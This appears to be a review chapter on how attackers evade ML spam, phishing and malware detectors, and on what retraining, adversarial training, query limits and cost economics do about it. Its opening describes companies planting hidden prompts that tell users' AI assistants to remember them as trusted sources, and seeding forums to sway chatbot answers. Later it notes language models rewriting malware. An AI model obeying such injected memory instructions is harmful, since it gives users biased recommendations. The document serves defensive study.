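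Some companies have tried to change what a user's assistant remembers. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of links in e-mail traffic and found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Most were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This could influence later conversations on other subjects. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software made the buttons easy to add to a website.

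Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many recommendations changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft's defences include blocking known prompts, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users see and delete what the assistant has stored.

Other companies post on sites that AI systems often read. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, Koebler (2026) reports that the moderators of a Reddit biohacking forum said sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were flooding it with posts to influence chatbots. The moderators banned all new posts on both subjects, which also stopped honest members from discussing them.

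These campaigns probably work best on subjects that few other pages cover. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes how a BBC reporter used the technique to present himself as journalism's leading hot-dog-eating champion, a subject on which chatbots had few other sources. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, similarly reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

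Caville and colleagues suggest that a recommender could give less weight to claims that no independent source supports, though they did not test this. On well-covered subjects, a seller would then gain less from editing a single page. Like defences against fake accounts, this would also hurt honest newcomers, whose claims have no independent support either.

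## Attack and defence over time

When a platform learns to catch one kind of manipulated text, sellers can switch to another. Most of the tests described so far measured a defence at a single moment. In practice, defenders deploy a model, attackers change their methods if doing so is worthwhile, defenders retrain on the results, and the cycle repeats. A detector that does well in its first test may be easy to evade a year later. Another may miss some attacks every day but still drive attackers away because they lose money on the attacks it catches.

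### The defender moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the operator of a spam filter the leader and all senders of e-mail together the follower. In a simple version of their model, the filter multiplies a message's features x by weights w, adds up the results, and blocks the message if this score is above 0. The senders then replace x with the x′ that minimises

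w·x′ + (ρ/2)·|x′ − x|²

The first term is the new score, and the second is the penalty for changing the message, which rises with ρ. The senders' best reply is x′ = x − w/ρ, which lowers the score by |w|²/ρ.

Suppose |w|² is 1 and ρ is 4, so senders can lower any score by 0.25. A spam message that scored 0.4 drops to 0.15, and the filter still blocks it. If the operator doubles every weight, the message starts at 0.8, but |w|² is now 4 and the sender can lower the score by 1.0, to −0.2. The two filters give the same results on all unaltered mail, but only the one with smaller weights blocks this message after the sender responds. An operator who can predict how senders will respond can therefore choose weights that work on the rewritten mail.

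Brückner and Scheffer thought adversarial training's assumption of a worst-case attacker was too pessimistic for spam and fraud, because a fraudster's profit is not the exact reverse of the operator's loss. The senders in their model only want to get messages delivered while keeping the penalty for changing them low. In one version of the model, senders added about 15 words to each spam message and deleted about 18 when the penalty was low, but altered fewer than two words in total when it was high.

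The test of the Stackelberg filters used about 480,000 messages from four collections. Each filter was trained on 400 old messages and then classified later ones in order of date. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in 5. It did no better than an earlier model in which both sides choose at the same time (16 wins and 14 losses). The advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the amount of training mail grew. The senders wrote all this mail without seeing the tested filters, so the results show that the filters coped with several years of change in spam, but not that they could withstand spammers responding directly to them.

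*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same order of play to people who want a favourable decision. A "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" may then change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant changes the input only if the cost is less than 2.

Their example is a school that considers how many books a child's parents own, because the number predicts success. Suppose the school wants to admit families with more than 50 books, and 100 books cost 2. If the school requires 51 books, a family with none can buy enough for about 1, and everyone gets in. If it requires 150, buying the rest is worthwhile only for families that already own more than 50. The school then makes no mistakes, but families with 51 to 149 books have to buy some they do not need. Stricter detectors can burden honest users in the same way.

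When costs have this simple form, the best rule scores an input by the cost of faking it. Hardt and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently. No efficient algorithm can do this for arbitrary costs unless P = NP, so *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. Half of the reviews were spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily write a longer review but loses income by leaving out a web address, and that followers are hard to gain. Their classifier beat a standard linear one even when there was little manipulation and the estimate of how much each change would burden a spammer was deliberately inaccurate. But the researchers calculated how spammers would respond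 instead of observing it, so the experiment provides more evidence about the method than about how real spammers behave.

### When an attack stops paying

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats leader-follower games as one case of a wider problem, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. For a detector, the most useful change would be fewer attacks. An attacker's average profit per attempt is

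success rate × payoff − cost per attempt

Suppose a spammer pays $2 for an account and earns $10 if its messages get through. The table compares three situations, using invented figures.

| Situation | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Average income | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no detector | $2 | 90% | $9 | $7 |
| detector | $2 | 30% | $3 | $1 |
| detector and phone check | $4 | 30% | $3 | −$1 |

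The detector cuts the success rate by two thirds, but spamming remains profitable. The phone check makes spamming unprofitable without changing the success rate, which stays at nearly one attempt in three. An attacker who earns $50 from each success would still make $11 per attempt, so the phone check stops petty spammers but not attackers with more to gain.

The defender's speed also matters. Suppose the spammer pays $1,000 to develop a new disguise that raises the success rate to 60 percent. The spammer then makes $2 per attempt and needs 500 attempts to recover the investment. If the defender retrains after 300 attempts and the disguise stops working, the spammer has lost $400.

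Researchers seldom measure how much money and time attacks and defences take. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time. Attack papers usually counted queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more work.

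### How retraining can undo a defence

Detectors get worse with age, even if attackers learn nothing about them. The Android detectors in the study by McFadden and colleagues had an average F1 of 80.4 in the first month after training, but 26.7 over three years without updates. Age also made evasion easier. With up to 20 queries per app, their learning attacker, REPLICANT, evaded the detectors with 70.0 percent of malware from the detectors' training year, 78.7 percent from the next year and 95.4 percent from the third year after training.

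Other detectors remain effective for longer. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reports that the performance of a phishing detector trained on nearly five-year-old data fell by only about 10 percent when it classified 6,000 current websites. A defender therefore has to determine how often to retrain from measurements on their own data.

Retraining can also remove protection that the defender added earlier. After two rounds of adversarial training, the toy detector from the earlier examples caught every version of the malicious file, but it also flagged a harmless backup program. If an analyst reports this false alarm, the training rule works in reverse, subtracting 0.1 from the weight of every feature in the backup program each time the detector flags it.

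| Stage | Score of backup program | Worst version of the malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| after adversarial training | 0.5 (flagged) | 0.4 (caught) |
| after first correction | 0.1 (flagged) | 0.0 (missed) |
| after second correction | −0.3 (passed) | −0.4 (missed) |

The analyst's label was correct and no attacker took part, yet the update undid the defence. An attacker could cause the same result deliberately by publishing harmless programs that resemble disguised malware and waiting for analysts to label them benign. Checking the labels would not reveal this poisoning, because every label is correct. Attackers can also aim to make the next model unusable, as with the mail that made SpamBayes block legitimate messages. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, which Apruzzese and colleagues cite, poisoning was the attack on machine learning that worried companies most.

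A defender could keep the altered malware in the training data and check every new model against old attacks before releasing it. In the toy example, this check would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the detector needs another feature to tell the two programs apart.

New attacks are a further difficulty because defenders have few examples of them at first. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) describes retraining on generated malware as an arms race and points out that new malware may work differently, not just be disguised differently. For instance, if ransomware starts using another process to encrypt files, disguised copies of the old version may not prepare a detector for the new one. Rullo instead creates artificial examples in the detector's internal representation, without building any programs. In Rullo's tests, this improved detection of unseen variants, but the artificial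 examples may not correspond to anything an attacker could make.

### Three years of monthly updates

McFadden and colleagues tested how retraining and adversarial training interact. They compared five ways of maintaining the same Android detectors over three years of later apps. In the versions with ordinary updates, analysts labelled the 400 new apps the detector was least certain about each month, and the detector learned from those labels. The last version learned from both new apps and altered malware.

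The table gives F1 and attack success, both in percent, over the whole period. One attacker had practised with full access to a detector. The other had practised on a substitute and saw only the target's classifications.

| Maintenance | F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| ordinary updates | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| adversarial training once, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
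| adversarial training once, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| updates with new apps and altered malware | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary updates almost doubled F1 but left the detectors nearly as easy to evade as before. A security team that tracked only F1 would have missed this weakness. Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks but did little to counter drift.

Adversarially training the detectors and then updating them worked only in part. Ordinary updates raised the success rate of the attacker with full access from 0.1 to 19.4 percent, probably because the new training data contained no altered apps to preserve the defence. Including altered malware in the updates solved this problem and lowered F1 by less than one point. This is good evidence that defenders should repeat adversarial training whenever they update their detectors.

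The low success rates do not show that the detectors could resist an attacker who also retrains. McFadden and colleagues fixed both attackers' strategies at the start, so neither could learn how the detectors had changed. In their earlier test, attackers with full access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent here. The two tests covered different periods, but the gap suggests that the detectors look much more robust when the attackers are fixed. The attackers also received no new pieces of code, although new code had raised their success rate to 91.3 percent in another test. With an F1 of 49, the detectors also made many mistakes on unaltered apps.

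A defender who repeats adversarial training must also choose which data to attack. The Windows detector in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* learns each month from a few new files and many older ones. When it was trained on PGD changes to the new files only, PGD still succeeded 28.6 percent of the time. Changing the older files as well reduced this to as little as 3.2 percent. Against MalGuise, another attack, altering the older files helped only slightly and made ordinary detection much worse. Operators therefore need to test an update routine against each attack separately.

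### Query limits and secrecy

Defenders can also make attacks harder without changing the model, by limiting how often anyone may query it and by hiding how it works. McFadden and colleagues' results show roughly how much each measure helps against a capable attacker.

REPLICANT developed its attack on a substitute, then either attacked the target with up to 20 queries per app or submitted apps already modified to evade the substitute. In the second method, the attacker cannot learn from the target's outputs. The table gives success rates in percent.

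| What the substitute shares with the target | Up to 20 queries | No learning from the target | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| type of model and features | 96.6 | 59.4 | 3.6 |
| features only | 87.4 | 44.7 | 5.8 |
| type of model only | 78.8 | 42.5 | 7.6 |
| neither | 73.0 | 41.3 | 8.5 |

Secrecy about both the model and its features reduced the success rate from 96.6 to 73.0 percent and more than doubled the number of queries. Preventing the attacker from learning through queries reduced the success rate much further, but about two in five apps still evaded detection. A limit of 100 queries per app would have made no difference, because the attacker rarely needed ten. The substitute and target models were trained on similar collections of apps, so an attacker with poorer data might do worse.

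Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. The law may also require a company to explain decisions such as credit scores. The table supports a more moderate view for malware. Keeping the design secret makes attacks harder with almost no downside for the defender, but a detector that depends on secrecy is unsafe.

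McFadden and colleagues found little support on Android for the claim, made in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that continue to learn. Their attacker did equally well when its substitute model came from a different training period, and ordinary monthly updates reduced the success rate from 93.9 to 88.5 percent for the attacker that saw only the detector's verdicts.

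### Slow feedback, costly accounts and human review

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries, and few posts reach the deep-learning model at the end. A spammer has to get past every layer and may not find out which post failed or why, because the final decision takes time and depends on more than one layer.

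Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how many attackers these layers stop. *Facebook Immune System*, an earlier paper by Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with full-time skilled staff, stolen accounts and worldwide networks of hijacked computers. Such attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so if each disguised item needs only about seven queries, as in McFadden's test, no single account has to behave unusually. Stolen accounts also weaken measures that make new accounts expensive, because the attacker does not have to open any. In the earlier example, the phone check works only if a stolen account costs about as much as a new one that has passed the check.

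Attackers also look for new sources of feedback, as spammers did when they put tracking images in e-mails. The systems that examine phishing messages after users report them help defenders learn about attacks, but they can also give attackers information. *Doubly Dangerous* (2025) used e-mail tracking to study these systems. The researchers could profile and evade them at every major e-mail service they tested, and they estimate that the weakness affects more than 2 billion users.

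Human review catches some of what software misses. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. The messages had all passed every automatic check, but the recipients recognised them as phishing. The study cannot show how many similar messages went unreported.

Expert review is slow and expensive. In July 2022, one security company's experts had to check 9,000 phishing samples by hand because its detector could not classify them with confidence. At five minutes each, that would take 750 hours, or about a month's work for five people. An attacker could add to this workload by sending many borderline pages.

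Some attackers hide harmful content from reviewers and scanners, so even the best content classifier never receives it. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined phishing addresses that Japan's national cyber security team had confirmed by hand between January 2023 and March 2025. Automatic scanners often could not retrieve the phishing page. In 38.8 percent of these cases, the site showed scanners something else or redirected them. In another 37.6 percent, it was unavailable or blocked the scanner, though some of these sites may have closed.

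Fast removal limits how long a successful evasion stays useful. Apruzzese (2022) noted in a talk that a phishing site becomes worthless once it is on a blocklist, and that most phishing attacks fail. Another research team tried to visit 15.7 million reported phishing addresses but could reach only 6.1 million, because of closed servers and network errors. Attackers respond to removal by setting up new sites, so it works best when it raises the cost of each site or shortens its life enough to make the next one unprofitable.

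### What attackers do in practice

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that compare a web page's appearance with that of known brands. On 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, the detectors performed 20.7 percent worse than on the tidier collections that researchers usually use.

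Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand. Many pages had evaded detection through simple changes, such as removing a logo or altering its colours. One fake Facebook page had the company's name in capital letters and a different font. Others left out the login form that a detector looked for. Some failures occurred without deliberate evasion, because real companies had changed their logos and the detectors' reference lists were out of date.

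Apruzzese and colleagues found much the same among the 9,000 uncertain phishing samples. Most looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, and when the researchers examined a few of the others closely, they found tricks that were decades old. A public database of AI incidents contained no case that involved gradients or optimised inputs.

This evidence may exclude the most effective optimised attacks, because the 9,000 samples were pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-optimised phishing page might make the detector confident that the page was harmless, in which case it would never have reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that real attackers never compute gradients. Still, attackers have little reason to use a difficult method if an easy one works. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why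 his team should prioritise optimised attacks when so many common ones already get past detection.

Random changes can also work well. McFadden and colleagues tested an attacker that added pieces of benign code to malware at random. With 20 queries per app, it did as well as two published attacks and nearly as well as APG, the strongest earlier method on Android. The researchers had carefully prepared these pieces, so a criminal without such a collection would need more effort.

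*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) concludes that most organisations do not immediately need robust models and can often reduce the risk through other design choices. This is reasonable advice for a company that faces mainly simple attacks. It is less convincing for e-mail services, app stores and large social networks, whose attackers are well funded and can reuse a successful method many times.

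### When automation makes attacks cheaper

The argument for simple attacks is that they take less effort, but automation may change this. Berlin said that building a tool to produce many different attacks that share no obvious sign takes more effort than the optimisation. Language models and learning agents can now do some of this work.

REPLICANT learns a general attack strategy once and reuses it, whereas older attacks start a new search for every app. Criminals with such a tool would not need to understand gradients. Rullo describes language models that rewrite malware while keeping its function, including a system that needs no additional training. Carlini and colleagues found that AI agents can also write programs that break published defences.

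Attackers are also beginning to automate the text of their messages, and researchers have started to test detectors on these messages. *SoK* (2025) reviews phishing written by language models and compares ten detectors on it, five from universities and five from industry. The main benefit to attackers may be that they can easily write a different message for each victim, which leaves filters with fewer repeated phrases to recognise.

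Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. It shows that automated attacks are possible, but not that criminals commonly use them against detectors. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still considered blind changes the more practical threat. Automation is therefore more likely to spread through ready-made tools than through criminals learning to optimise attacks themselves. Free software has already brought automation to companies that try to steer AI assistants' recommendations.

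A fall in development costs can make an unprofitable attack profitable. In the earlier example, a new disguise cost $1,000 to develop and made $2 per attempt, so the spammer lost $400 if the defender retrained after 300 attempts. If an AI agent can develop the same disguise for $100, the spammer makes a $500 profit before the defender retrains. To make the disguise unprofitable again, the defender would have to retrain within 50 attempts or raise the cost of each attempt.
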